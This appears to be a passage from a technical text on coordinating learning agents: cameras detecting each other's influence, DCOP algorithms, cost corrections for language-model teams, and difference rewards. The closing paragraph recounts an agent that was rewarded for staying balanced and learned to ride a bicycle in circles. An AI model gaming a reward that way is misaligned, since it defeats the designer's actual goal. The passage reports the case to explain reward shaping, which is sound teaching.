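The amount of randomness needed can also be large. In the three-camera simulation, the cameras began by acting entirely at random, then reduced their exploration by a tenth every 10,000 steps. They reliably identified which neighbour's pan angle mattered until exploration fell to about 66%. Below that, one measure still identified the pan influence perfectly, but others were right in only about 80% of runs, where guessing would have been right in half. The influence of zoom was even harder to identify. These figures come from ten runs of one scenario, so 66% is not a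 general threshold.

That much exploration would rarely be acceptable in a live system. At the hypothetical junction with five signal plans described earlier, choosing at random 66% of the time would raise the average delay from 20 seconds to about 33. The preprint suggests discarding some of the non-random samples instead. If a neighbour explores 10% of the time, an agent could keep all 10 random samples in every 100 and only five of the others, so that two-thirds of the retained samples were random. Collecting 3,000 samples would then take 20,000 steps, or about six weeks at a junction that chooses a plan every three minutes.

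### Adding a neighbour's setting to the state

Once an agent has found that a neighbour influences it, it can add that neighbour's setting to its own state. Suppose one of the two saw robots is still choosing at random whether to push or pull. If the other robot cannot see its partner's action, the saw will move half the time whichever action it chooses. If its Q-table has separate rows for "partner pushes" and "partner pulls", it can learn to do the opposite of its partner and move the saw every time.

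The agent keeps what it has already learned. If the neighbour's setting has twelve possible values, each old row becomes twelve new rows that start with copies of its estimates. Later rewards correct those estimates where the neighbour matters. If the influence turns out to be false, the agent merges the rows again by averaging them. To limit false detections, Rudolph and colleagues require a neighbour's measured influence to exceed that of a fictitious neighbour by a set factor, and they add only the highest-ranked setting at each check.

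An agent that responds to a neighbour's current setting has to wait until the neighbour has chosen it. If two agents each waited for the other, neither would ever act. So when the effects are immediate, only one agent in each pair can respond to the other, and longer chains of waiting agents must not form a loop. Delayed influences avoid this problem because the agent responds to a setting its neighbour has already chosen.

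### The 2016 camera experiment

In *A Mutual Influence-based Learning Algorithm* (2016), Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner tested how much this extra information helped. They simulated three cameras, two with overlapping views and one standing apart. The system earned 1 point for detecting a new target and 2.5 for a target seen by several cameras at once, because views from different angles allow a 3D reconstruction. At each step, a camera could raise, lower or keep its pan, tilt and zoom.

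An earlier measurement had shown that the overlapping neighbour's pan angle influenced the first camera most, followed by the neighbour's tilt, while the neighbour's zoom had little influence. The researchers then added different combinations of these settings to the first camera's state.

They compared the results with *Distributed W-Learning*, which Dusparic and Cahill designed for systems with many agents. It builds on W-learning, in which an agent has a separate Q-learner for each of its goals. Each learner proposes an action and keeps a W-value, an estimate of how much it loses when the agent follows another learner's proposal. For example, if a learner expected 15 from its own proposal but the action taken brought 11, it lost 4. The learner with the highest W-value decides the next action.

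The distributed version adds "remote" learners, which use a neighbour's state and reward to learn which of the agent's own actions help that neighbour. A *cooperation coefficient*, *C*, scales the remote learners' W-values. If a local learner has a W-value of 3 and a remote one has 10, then at *C* = 0.2 the remote value counts as 2 and the agent takes the local learner's action. At *C* = 0.4 it counts as 4, and the agent acts to help its neighbour. Multiplying a negative value by 0.2 would raise it, for example from −10 to −2, so the system divides negative values by *C* instead, which gives −50.

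Each version ran 20 times for 500,000 steps.

| Method | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 83 |
| Distributed W-Learning, best setting (*C* = 0.2) | 96 |
| Q-learning with the neighbour's tilt added | 90 |
| Q-learning with the neighbour's pan added | 225 |

At *C* = 0.4 and above, Distributed W-Learning did no better than independent learning. Adding tilt and zoom to pan slowed learning at first and allowed some small improvements later, but the overall result was similar. With tilt alone, only a few runs found a nearly optimal strategy. One run at 225 and nineteen at 83 would give an average of about 90.

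The design of Distributed W-Learning probably explains part of the gap. Its remote learners take the neighbour's reward into account, but each learner receives only one camera's state. A learner given the neighbour's direction but not its own camera's cannot predict whether turning left will bring the two views together. Adding the neighbour's pan gives a single learner both directions.

### Was the comparison fair?

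Rudolph and colleagues tuned the learning rate and discount factor on a single camera because a full search for the best learning parameters would have taken too much computation. They used the resulting values, 0.3 and 0.6, for every method. Those values may suit ordinary Q-learning better than Distributed W-Learning, whose learners also have to predict how their actions affect a neighbour. However, Distributed W-Learning was the only method with a parameter tuned on the full task, since the researchers tried ten values of *C*. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap between 96 and 225, but nobody can tell by how much without running the full search.

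The pan-based learner had a different advantage. It received the results of an influence measurement made before the run, and the time spent measuring was not counted. The published measurements extend to 50,000 steps, a tenth of a run.

The comparison between pan and tilt is more convincing. Both versions used the same algorithm and parameters, and each added one of the neighbour's settings. Adding pan, which the test had ranked higher, gave a far better result than adding tilt. This supports the ranking but does not show that the cameras needed one, because adding all three of the neighbour's settings worked about as well as adding pan alone. With only one relevant neighbour, a designer could have included all three settings and skipped the test.

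In the later preprint, cameras looked for influences while they learned, which answers the objection about measuring beforehand. Six cameras stood among pillars that blocked some of their views, so only five of the fifteen possible pairs could see a common area. Over ten runs, their average reward rose above 3, while independent learners reached only about 2. Detection worked almost equally well with 3,000 and 10,000 samples, and in one run the researchers examined, the links the cameras found reflected the true pattern of overlap. But exploration again started at 100% and fell slowly, so the cameras performed poorly for a long time before improving. The researchers also did not compare the method with Distributed W-Learning.

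### The cost of watching more neighbours

Detection becomes more useful as the number of agents grows, because no table can hold every agent's settings. In the six-camera test, each camera had 72 states, from 12 pan angles, 3 tilt angles and 2 zoom levels.

| What the camera's state includes | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Its own settings | 72 |
| Its own settings and one neighbour's pan | 864 |
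| All settings of two cameras | 5,184 |
| All settings of six cameras | about 139 billion |

Even useful additions slow learning, because each one spreads the same experience over more rows.

Detection also takes more computation as the number of agents grows. With *n* agents and *k* settings each, a full check needs *n*(*n* − 1)*k* calculations, or 90 for the six cameras and 29,700 for a hundred. If 1% of the tests on unrelated settings gave a false alarm, a hundred cameras could produce nearly 300 false detections in one round. Rudolph suggests checking neighbours one at a time, perhaps starting with the nearest. He also recommends repeating the checks using only recent samples, because roadworks or a partly broken camera can remove an influence that used to exist.

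Every agent also has to disclose its settings, or its rewards if the neighbour does the calculation, which separate owners may refuse to allow. Later work has looked for ways to coordinate with less disclosure. According to paluno, a software research institute at the University of Duisburg-Essen, its researcher Paul-Andrei Dragan presented a method called CoADAPT in 2023 in which systems exchange information about possible conflicts between their adaptations but keep their preferences private. They also do not have to share every detail of their planned changes.

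### Knowing about an influence is not the same as caring about it

An agent that adds a neighbour's setting to its state still optimises its own reward. It learns how to respond to the neighbour but gives no weight to its effect on the neighbour. This made little difference in the camera experiments, because a joint view benefited the cameras that shared it.

The two traffic signals in the previous section have conflicting objectives. Even if A detects B's influence and adds B's signal plan to its state, A still gets a shorter queue by sending its cars towards the congested junction. A would hold its cars back only if B's queue grew long enough to block A's own traffic.

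The test also does not give A the information it needs for this purpose. A's records show how B affects A, but the evidence of A's effect on B is in B's records. B could report it to A, but the report would not change A's choice unless A's objective gave some weight to the effect on B.

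## Sharing costs and coordinating changes between neighbours

If junction B reported its costs to junction A, A could add them to its own, and holding cars back when B is congested could then lower A's total. But the reports have to be accurate and recent, and even perfect reports cannot help a system that improves only when several agents change together. Finding such joint changes takes more messages and time.

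### Writing the problem as a graph

Researchers usually describe this kind of task as a *distributed constraint optimisation problem*, or DCOP. The survey *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (2016) defines one by five things:

- a set of agents
- a set of variables, such as the signal plan at each junction
- a finite list of possible values for each variable
- a set of cost functions, each of which depends on only some of the variables
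- a rule that assigns each variable to the agent that controls it.

A solution gives every variable a value, and the best solution minimises the sum of the cost functions:

*F*(*x*) = Σ *fₖ*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the variables that cost function *fₖ* depends on. A designer can also set hard limits by using cost functions that forbid certain combinations of values.

A *constraint graph* links every two variables that share a cost function. Research on multi-agent learning calls much the same structure a *coordination graph*, often with learned estimates in place of known costs. The graph can make a large problem compact to describe. A hundred junctions with ten plans each have 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of plans. But if the junctions form a 10 × 10 grid and only adjacent ones affect each other, there are 180 links with 100 combinations each, so the whole problem takes only 18,000 numbers to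 describe.

DCOPs are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. The classical version also assumes that the agents cooperate fully, that they know the costs and that nothing changes while they search. A live system has to find out which agents affect which others and estimate the costs before it can formulate a DCOP. Niemann and Müller-Schloer state explicitly that their method starts from agents that already have complete information about their influence on one another.

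### Adding the neighbours' costs

In their 2013 method, each agent controls one variable and every cost belongs to a pair of agents. Agent *i*'s own cost *fᵢ* is the sum of the costs on its links, and the global objective is the sum of all the agents' costs. Each agent then chooses its setting by an extended cost:

*Eᵢ*(*xᵢ*) = *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*) + Σ *rᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*)

The sum covers the agent's neighbours, and *rᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*) is the cost that neighbour *j* last reported while agent *i* was using setting *xᵢ*. The agents follow these steps:

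1. Each agent picks a random setting and sends it to its neighbours.
2. When it has received their settings, it calculates its own cost and sends them that too.
3. It stores each cost it receives next to the setting it last sent to that neighbour.
4. It calculates the extended cost of each of its settings and picks the cheapest.
5. If its setting or its cost has changed, it sends both to its neighbours. It then returns to step 3.

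The method is attractive for its simplicity, since an agent keeps its existing optimisation routine and only the objective changes. It also accepts settings that vary continuously, unlike the DCOP algorithms the paper reviews.

### Four agents at a poor equilibrium

Niemann and Müller-Schloer illustrate the method with a four-agent example based on work by Modi and colleagues. Agent 1 is linked to agents 2, 3 and 4, and agents 3 and 4 are linked to each other. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. If both agents on a link choose 0, the link costs 1. If both choose 1, it costs nothing, and if they choose differently, it costs 2.

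The best configuration is all ones, with a total cost of zero. If the agents all start at zero, their own costs are 3, 1, 2 and 2. These add up to 8 because each of the four links is counted twice, once for each agent it connects. No agent can lower its own cost by changing alone. The table compares what each agent calculates with what would happen if it switched and the others did not.

| Agent | Extended cost of staying at 0 | Extended cost of switching to 1 | True cost to the agent and its neighbours if it alone switches |
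|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 4 | 11 |

Every agent should switch according to the method's calculation, but all four would stay at zero if they knew what their neighbours' costs would become. Agent 1 is a neighbour of all the others, so its true figure of 14 is the total for the whole system, up from 8.

The method escapes because no neighbour has yet reported a cost for setting 1, so the formula adds nothing to it, while setting 0 carries the neighbours' full costs. Some of those costs have nothing to do with the choice. For example, agent 1 reports a cost of 3 to agent 2, but only 1 of that comes from the link they share. In effect, the method gives a bonus to settings an agent has not tried. This behaves like exploration, although the paper presents it as a way of taking neighbours into account.

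Exploration helps here, because the total cost falls to 4 if agents 1, 3 and 4 all switch, and to zero once agent 2 follows. In the run that the paper illustrates, agents 1 and 4 switch first, which raises the total from 8 to 12, and agents 2 and 3 then bring it down to zero. If the agents apply each setting as soon as they choose it, the system's users bear the higher cost until it comes down.

### The same steps in lockstep

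The result also depends on when messages arrive. Suppose all four agents follow the published steps at the same moment, each using the messages sent in the previous round.

| Round | Settings of agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 | True total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 14 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 |
| 4 and later | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 |

The agents find the best configuration in the first round and then abandon it. Each agent calculates the cost it reports before it learns that the others are also changing setting, so agent 1 reports a cost of 6 although its cost is now 0. Agent 2 adds that 6 to its own cost of 0 for setting 1. The total for setting 0 is lower, at 2 + 3 = 5, so agent 2 switches back. Agents 3 and 4 make the same mistake, comparing 10 for setting 1 with 9 for setting 0. Agent 1 switches back in the next round. By then the agents have recorded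 costs for both settings, so they no longer favour an untried one and remain at setting 0 permanently.

Niemann and Müller-Schloer designed the method for agents that update at different times, and they note that its course is not deterministic. The calculation shows how much the outcome depends on that irregular timing. An engineer could reduce the risk by sending each reported cost with the neighbours' settings used to calculate it, so that the receiver can ignore outdated reports. But this would not restore the agents' escape from zero, because accurate costs also keep them there.

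### Tests on two small grids

Niemann and Müller-Schloer tested the method on grids of four and nine agents. Each agent had two settings and was linked to the adjacent agents. The agents were of four types with different cost tables, so they could not find the best configuration by ignoring one another. The method has no rule for stopping, so the researchers interrupted each run after 50 milliseconds and recorded the configuration at that moment. They ran the method 20 times on each grid.

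| Grid | Optimum | Random choice | Mean result | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 6 | 12 | 8.1 | 65% |
| 3 × 3 | 16 | 35 | 19.1 | 84% |

The last column divides the improvement over random choice by the largest improvement possible. On the small grid, this is (12 − 8.1) / (12 − 6). The paper calls the results nearly optimal, which is generous for a method that missed about a third of the possible improvement on a problem with only 16 configurations. One of the 2 × 2 runs ended at 18, the highest possible cost. The researchers attribute this to the sudden interruption and found that the total dropped below 10 soon afterwards. That is a fair explanation, but a live system has to use whatever configuration it has at a given moment.

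The two grids do not test whether agents can escape a poor equilibrium, because neither grid has one. With the four types numbered from 0 to 3, the printed cost formula reproduces both optima, and in every other configuration at least one agent could lower the total cost by changing alone. Given enough time, agents that took turns and used accurate costs would therefore reach the optimum from any starting point, so the average of 8.1 is evidence that the method's inaccurate records do some harm, at least within 50 milliseconds.

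The tests also provide little evidence about larger systems, because nine agents with two settings each have only 512 configurations, which a computer can check one by one. The paper gives no message counts to compare with those of other methods. Its authors acknowledge that they have not proved that the method reaches even a local optimum, and say that they first need to make the extended objectives stabilise.

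### Searching for joint changes

Other methods search for the best combination directly. The paper's benchmark on the grids was ADOPT, which Modi and colleagues published in 2005. ADOPT always finds the optimum. It arranges the agents in a tree so that any two agents that share a cost are on the same branch. Agents send their current settings down the tree and costs up it. Each agent keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best cost its part of the tree can achieve, and tries the setting with the smallest lower bound first. The search ends when the two bounds are equal. ADOPT needs little memory, but the number of messages can grow exponentially with the number of agents, and it does not guarantee a usable answer if interrupted.

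DPOP, another complete method from 2005, sends fewer but larger messages. In the four-agent example, agent 1 is at the top of the tree, agents 2 and 3 are on separate branches below it, and agent 4 is below agent 3. This calculation counts each link once, so the total for all zeros is 4, not 8.

Agent 4 works out the lowest total cost of its two links for each combination of settings that agents 1 and 3 might choose. It sends these costs to agent 3. They are 0 if both agents choose 1, and 2 in the other three cases. Agent 3 adds the cost of its link to agent 1, finds its own best setting for each choice agent 1 could make, and sends agent 1 the resulting costs, which are 3 if agent 1 chooses 0 and 0 if it chooses 1. Agent 2 sends costs of 1 and 0 for the same two choices. The total cost is 3 + 1 = 4 if agent 1 chooses 0 and 0 + 0 = 0 if it chooses 1, so it chooses 1. It passes its choice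 down, and the others choose 1 in turn.

DPOP's agents solve the problem with six messages, because each table covers settings that no agent has tried. In Niemann and Müller-Schloer's method, an agent reports only its cost at a single setting, so its neighbours cannot tell how it would respond to a change. DPOP's agents also agree on their settings by message before any of them changes its real setting, which avoids the temporary rise in cost.

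However, the tables can become enormous. If an agent's best cost depends on six others with ten settings each, its table has a million entries. For the grid of 100 junctions, the largest table would have at least ten billion.

Searching for a *k-optimal* solution falls between testing single changes and a complete search. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) defines a solution as *k*-optimal if no change to *k* or fewer variables improves it. All zeros is 2-optimal in the four-agent example, where switching any two agents together raises the total from 8 to at least 10. It is not 3-optimal, because agents 1, 3 and 4 can reduce the total to 4 by switching together, an improvement that a designer who checked only single and paired changes would miss.

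The computation needed grows quickly with group size. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and if each agent has ten settings, a group of three has 1,000 combinations. The search can skip any group whose members the graph does not connect, since their changes do not interact. *Region-optimal* methods choose groups by size or by distance in the graph, and solve each group's problem exactly while the rest of the system stays fixed. They bound how far the result can be from the optimum.

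Three methods that need fewer resources do not guarantee such a limit. In MGM, each agent sends its neighbours the amount it could gain by changing its setting, and changes only if its gain is the largest among them. The total cost never rises, but when all settings are zero, no agent can gain by changing alone, so none does. DSA adds random choices, which sometimes move the system out of a poor equilibrium. In Max-Sum, agents repeatedly exchange estimates of the best cost for each setting. This finds the optimum if the graph has no loops, but may never settle if it has one, as it does here between agents 1, 3 and 4.

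The survey gives the worst-case complexity of each method as an order of magnitude. In the table, *n* is the number of agents, *d* the number of settings per agent, *l* the largest number of neighbours any agent has and *t* the number of rounds. The induced width *w* measures how far the graph is from being a tree, and is 1 for a tree and 2 for the four-agent example.

| Method | Guarantee | Messages in total | Size of the largest message | Computation per agent |
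|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADOPT | Optimum | *dⁿ* | *n* | *dⁿ* |
| DPOP | Optimum | *n* | *dʷ* | *dʷ* |
| Region-optimal | Limit on the error | *tn²* | *dʷ* | *tdʷ* |
| Max-Sum | Optimum without loops | *tnl* | *d* | *tdˡ* |
| MGM and DSA | None | *tnl* | 1 | *tld* |

On the grid of 100 junctions, one round of MGM takes 720 messages of a single number each, since every junction sends its setting and then its possible gain to each neighbour. A traffic network could exchange these within seconds. MGM, DSA and the region-optimal methods also produce usable solutions before they finish, which suits a system whose conditions may change during the search. ADOPT and DPOP are better suited to long-lasting decisions in small groups of agents or, for DPOP, in sparse graphs.

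### Correcting a local objective

Recent work has returned to the question of what a neighbour's report should contain. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, study teams of agents that each control one part of a shared solution. The agents in their main experiment use large language models, but the theory covers any search procedure. Each agent has a local objective, and a *correction* tells it what that objective misses:

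correction = change in the global cost − change in the local cost

The invented junctions described earlier show how this works. Signal A is releasing 15 cars a minute towards B, which has no room for them. It could instead release 12 onto the empty road. A's own queue would then be 3 cars longer, raising its local cost by 3, but the total cost for both junctions would fall by 12. The correction is therefore −12 − 3 = −15, which corresponds to the 15 cars that would no longer join B's queue. When A adds the correction to its local change of +3, it gets the true change of −12 and picks the better plan.

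Niemann and Müller-Schloer's formula adds neighbours' reported costs to settings the agent has already used. Ilin and Richtárik instead fix the correction at zero for the current setting and apply it to the alternatives, where the agent needs the information. The correction also has to differ between alternatives, because adding the same amount to all of them would not change their order.

In each round, the agents search at the same time while the shared solution stays fixed. A *verifier* then calculates the true global cost of each proposal, and a coordinator decides which proposals to accept. The coordinator is needed because proposals that lower the cost separately can raise it together. In one of the paper's examples, two agents can each lower the cost from 2 to 1 by changing alone, but if both change, it rises to 3. The basic version of the method therefore sorts the agents into groups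 whose members share no cost term, so that gains within a group add up, and accepts the improvements of one group per round. A second version checks combinations of proposals from different groups and accepts the best one. In both versions, the accepted solution never gets worse.

### When corrected agents reach the optimum

Ilin and Richtárik prove a bound on how quickly the remaining gap to the optimum closes. After *K* rounds, the expected gap is at most

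(1 − α)ᴷ × initial gap + (*B*/α)[1 − (1 − α)ᴷ], with α = μ*q*/κ

The result depends on three conditions. The first is that corrections are accurate at an agent's truly best option and at the one it proposes. *B* measures the remaining error at these two options, and large errors elsewhere do not matter. The second is that each agent's search finds, on average, at least a fraction *q* of the improvement available under its corrected objective. The third is that single-agent changes can always make progress, meaning that the best improvements available to the agents add up to at least μ times the remaining gap. κ is the number of groups into which the coordinator sorts the agents.

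With the invented values μ = 0.6, *q* = 0.5 and κ = 3, α is 0.1. With exact corrections, the bound falls by 10% a round and drops below a tenth of the initial gap after 22 rounds. If errors in the corrections make *B* equal to 2, the bound levels off at 2/0.1 = 20. Searching longer in each round improves *q* but cannot remove the effect of wrong corrections. The system may still do better than the bound, because an error that does not change which option looks best does no harm.

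The third condition rules out poor equilibria. Ilin and Richtárik give an example with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The cost is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if only one switches to 1, and 0 if both switch. When both are at 0, neither agent can lower the cost by switching alone, even with a perfect correction. They compare this to two software modules whose shared interface an engineer can change only by editing both at once. Niemann and Müller-Schloer's four agents have the same problem when all are at 0. If agent 1 switched, its local cost would rise by 3 and the exact correction would add another 3, which matches the rise in total cost from 8 to 14. Every agent therefore stays at 0, and the total cost remains 8 above the optimum.

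No rule for accepting proposals can solve this, because none of the agents proposes a change. Ilin and Richtárik suggest that two agents could merge their parts after a round without progress, or that agents could submit several alternatives for the coordinator to combine. They tested neither idea. Merging two agents would solve their example but not the four-agent one, where three agents have to move.

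### Nine robots on a shared floor

The main experiment tests the correction on robot routing. Nine robots had to cross a 16 × 16 grid with walls, and three language-model agents each planned the routes of three robots. The global cost was the sum of the arrival times plus 100 for each collision, with a further penalty for robots that did not arrive. An agent's local objective covered only its own robots. Once the verifier found a collision between two agents' robots, each agent saw the route of the other agent's robot and took that pair into account from then on.

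The researchers ran the corrected team 20 times on each of two maps. All 40 runs delivered every robot without collisions, and the final costs averaged 5.9 and 7.2 above the optimum of about 145. When the researchers removed the correction but kept the verifier, only 2 of 20 runs ended safely, and the average gaps from the optimum rose to 313 and 181. In 13 of the 20, the search froze when every agent's part was already optimal by its own objective. The verifier could reject bad plans, but the agents had no information to guide them to better ones.

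This is stronger evidence for sharing costs than the grid tests of 2013, because the two teams differed only in what the agents knew about each other's robots, but it comes from one language model and two maps. A single agent in charge of all nine robots also did well, with safe plans in 39 of 40 runs, although its average gaps were larger. The team took about eight minutes per run, which is acceptable for planning a delivery round but far too slow for a server that reallocates jobs every few seconds.

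Checking combinations of proposals instead of accepting one agent's change per round shortened the search by about 30%. Accepting all proposals without checking them did not reliably speed up the search, and it made the plan worse in 32 of 185 rounds on the first map and 37 of 148 on the second.

The researchers also calculated exactly what each agent could have achieved, to test the theory's conditions on the recorded runs. At the start of every round, single-agent changes could recover a substantial part of the gap, with μ at least 0.43 on one map and 0.70 on the other. Six runs ended in configurations that only a joint change of two agents could improve, but all six were within 3 of the optimum. The bound always held but was often loose. In a larger version with 18 robots, the final bound was 396, while the observed gap was 13.

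Corrections also take effort to obtain. In a separate experiment, a program had to choose how to run database queries whose cost it did not know in advance. Learning costs from earlier queries took 35% less time than measuring the alternatives beforehand when a few high-cost cases kept recurring, but 64% more when high-cost cases were common and rarely recurred. Neighbours that repeatedly meet the same situations therefore have more to gain from storing one another's costs.

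### What the verifier has to measure

The theory assumes that the verifier returns the exact global cost of any proposal before the system adopts it. A route planner can do this by counting collisions in the planned routes. A traffic network would need either a simulator, with the errors described earlier, or a trial of the proposal on real drivers. If the verifier underestimates a cost, the coordinator may accept a change that makes the system worse.

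Ilin and Richtárik also state that their guarantees cover only the specified objective, so even perfect corrections don't protect anything the designer left out of it. Sharing costs aligns the agents' choices with the global objective, so mistakes in that objective affect all of them at once.

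## Rewarding each agent for its contribution to the whole

Neighbours' corrections add what an agent's local objective omits. A designer can instead replace the reward, so that the agent learns directly from its effect on the whole system. Wolpert and Tumer call this an inverse problem because the designer starts with the desired system behaviour and works back to rewards that will produce it. They point out that a designer of artificial agents has more freedom than a regulator, who can only add penalties to goals that people already have. The designer has much less of this freedom if the agents belong to different owners.

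### Ten users of one resource

Suppose *x* users share a resource that produces *x* × exp(−*x*/5) in total. They split the output equally, and anyone who stays out earns nothing. (The example is invented, but several experiments in this field use the same formula.) A designer could reward each user with its own share, with the total, or with the *difference reward*:

*Dᵢ* = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ)

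Here *G* is the global objective, *z* is what all the agents did, and *z*₋ᵢ is the same situation without agent *i*'s action.

| Users | Total | Each user's share | Each user's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.819 | 0.819 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0.449 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 0.368 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 1.81 | 0.301 | −0.032 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 0.165 | −0.127 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 0.135 | −0.134 |

If each user's reward is its own share, all ten users stay, because 0.135 is more than the zero they would get by leaving, and the total is only 1.35. With the difference reward, the tenth user gets 1.35 − 1.49, or −0.134, so it does better by leaving. Users keep leaving until five remain, where the total peaks at 1.84. A sixth user would lose 0.032 by entering, and any of the five would lose 0.042 by leaving.

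The difference reward equals a user's own share minus the losses it causes the others. The tenth user receives 0.135 but lowers the share of each of the other nine from 0.165 to 0.135, a total loss of 0.270. Economists have long proposed road tolls on the same principle, and such a toll would also prevent Braess's paradox.

The users cannot tell from the reward which of them should leave, because all ten have a difference reward of −0.134 at the same moment. If they all left together, the total would fall to zero, so they still have to take turns or damp their changes.

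### Factoredness and learnability

Rewarding everyone with the total would also encourage the tenth user to leave, since the total would rise from 1.35 to 1.49. The subtraction matters because the total also changes whenever anyone else acts. Suppose a user enters when four others are inside, bringing the total to 1.84. Next time it stays out while nine others are inside, and the total is 1.49. From these totals, it might conclude that entering is worth 0.35, although entering raised the total by only 0.042 the first time and would have lowered it by 0.134 the second time. Its difference rewards would have been 0.042 for entering and zero for staying out.

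Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, judge a reward by two properties. A system is *factored* if a change in one agent's behaviour, with the others' held fixed, raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the global objective. *Learnability* measures how well an agent can distinguish its own effect from those of the others.

Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, turned factoredness into a percentage, the share of an agent's possible changes that move its reward and the global objective in the same direction. They define learnability as a ratio:

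learnability = change in the agent's reward when it alone acts differently / change in its reward when only the others act differently

They average this ratio over many alternative situations. A simple example compares the effect of one user leaving a resource it shares with nine others with the effect of five others leaving. The factoredness figures below assume that any number of others from zero to nine is equally likely.

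| Reward | Factoredness | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Own share | 50% | 0.135 / 0.233 = 0.58 |
| Global objective | 100% | 0.134 / 0.486 = 0.28 |
| Difference reward | 100% | 0.134 / 0.176 = 0.76 |

A user always gets a larger share by entering, but entering helps the group only when at most four others are inside. The global objective *G* is factored by definition, but its learnability is poor here and generally gets worse as more agents join. The difference reward *Dᵢ* is factored because the subtracted term does not depend on the agent's own action, so any change the agent makes alters *Dᵢ* and *G* by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the variation that the other agents cause.

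A designer could make learnability infinite by ignoring the other agents. Agogino and Tumer's "perfectly learnable" reward is the value the global objective would have if the agent were alone. Here that value is 0.819 for entering, however crowded the resource is. Its factoredness is also only 50%, so the agent would quickly learn to do the wrong thing.

### Rovers that compete for tokens

*Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) reports an early experiment with 40 simulated rovers on a 20 × 20 grid. Tokens worth between 0 and 1 lay on the squares and disappeared once collected. The rovers had 20 moves per episode, after which they returned to their starting positions and the tokens reappeared. The global objective was the total value collected. In the first layout, the most valuable tokens were in one corner.

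Rovers rewarded for the tokens they personally collected did worse than rovers that moved at random, because they all headed for the same corner. Rovers that received the global objective did slightly better but learned slowly. Rovers with difference rewards did very well, and one version came close to the best possible result. Tumer and Agogino then enlarged the problem to 100 rovers on a 32 × 32 grid with 32 moves. The global reward did even worse, while the difference rewards were largely unaffected.

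A smaller example in the same paper shows why rewarding each rover only for the tokens it collects can lower the team's total. Two rovers have two moves each, and there are two tokens, worth 10 and 5. The second rover can take the token worth 10 on its first move, but the first rover would otherwise reach it one move later. If each rover is rewarded only for its own tokens, the second takes the token worth 10, the first gets nothing, and the total is 10. The second rover's difference reward for this is zero, because the team would have collected that token without it. Taking the other token instead gives the second rover a difference reward of 5 and raises the total to 15.

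The size of the advantage depends on the layout, and Tumer and Agogino designed these layouts to expose coordination problems. Selfish rovers did much better when moderately valuable tokens surrounded the valuable corner, because they collected useful tokens as they crowded towards it. When the tokens were in random clusters, selfish rovers again did poorly, while rovers using difference rewards still did well.

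### What the subtraction requires

The subtracted term describes something that did not happen, so nobody can measure it directly. How hard it is to calculate depends on the global objective.

Wolpert and Tumer studied 60 agents that each decide which nights of the week to visit a bar. Enjoyment on each night follows the same kind of formula as the shared resource, and the global objective is the total over all seven nights. If each agent goes out once a week, the other six nights are the same with or without it, so they cancel out of its reward. The agent therefore needs only the attendance on its own night to calculate this reward, whereas the global reward requires the attendance on all seven.

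Agogino and Tumer describe the opposite case. Their 30 rovers observe points of interest, and only the closest observation of each point counts. To calculate its contribution, a rover has to know where all the others are, whereas a central computer could calculate the global reward once and broadcast it to every rover. Agogino and Tumer also tested a difference reward based only on what each rover could observe. It was much more factored than rewarding rovers for their own observations, and in some situations it was more learnable than the full difference reward.

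They compared these rewards before training any rovers. They recorded the situations that rovers met while moving at random, calculated each reward's factoredness and learnability in those situations, and mapped the results. In their harder test, where the points of interest moved after every episode, this method found a good reward about a hundred times faster than full learning trials.

For a traffic signal, there may be no formula for the delay that would have occurred under another plan, but a simulator can estimate it. An error in the estimate does not change the order of an agent's options if it is the same for all of them, though errors that vary from round to round add noise. Suppose a model of the shared resource puts the total for nine users at 1.29 instead of 1.49. If the system uses that estimate for both options, the tenth user's reward is 1.35 − 1.29 = 0.06 for entering and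 1.49 − 1.29 = 0.20 for staying out, so staying out is still better by about 0.13. A shortcut such as fixing the reward for staying out at zero is more dangerous, because it would make this user enter.

Instead of removing an agent's action, the designer can replace it with any fixed default, and the reward remains factored. Wolpert and Tumer compared three defaults for the bar: visiting on no night, visiting on every night, and a fictitious average that spreads the agent's visits over the week. Over 20 runs, the average performed well however many nights the agents went out. Visiting every night was a poor default when agents went out only once or twice. Since all three rewards were factored, the differences came from learnability. With the average default, however, an agent again needs to know the attendance for all seven nights.

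### Poor equilibria remain

A factored reward ensures that no agent gains by harming the whole, but not that the agents find the best configuration. Wolpert and Tumer state that when every agent has optimised its reward given what the others do, the global objective may be only at a local maximum.

In the climbing game described earlier, for example, the agents can get stuck at a reward of 7, although switching together would bring them 11. Suppose the designer gives agent A a difference reward with the safe action a2 as the default. At the poor equilibrium, A's reward for a1 is 7 − 6 = 1. Switching alone to a0 would bring −30 − 6 = −36, so A stays, as it would with the global reward. The difference reward helps A learn the value of each action sooner, but to reach 11 the agents still need one of the methods for finding joint changes.

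### Adding hints through reward shaping

Designers often know something about what a good solution looks like. *Reward shaping* uses this knowledge to give agents extra rewards that guide them towards it, but poorly chosen rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent had to learn to ride a bicycle to a destination. The agent received a bonus for every moment it stayed balanced, and it learned to ride in circles instead.

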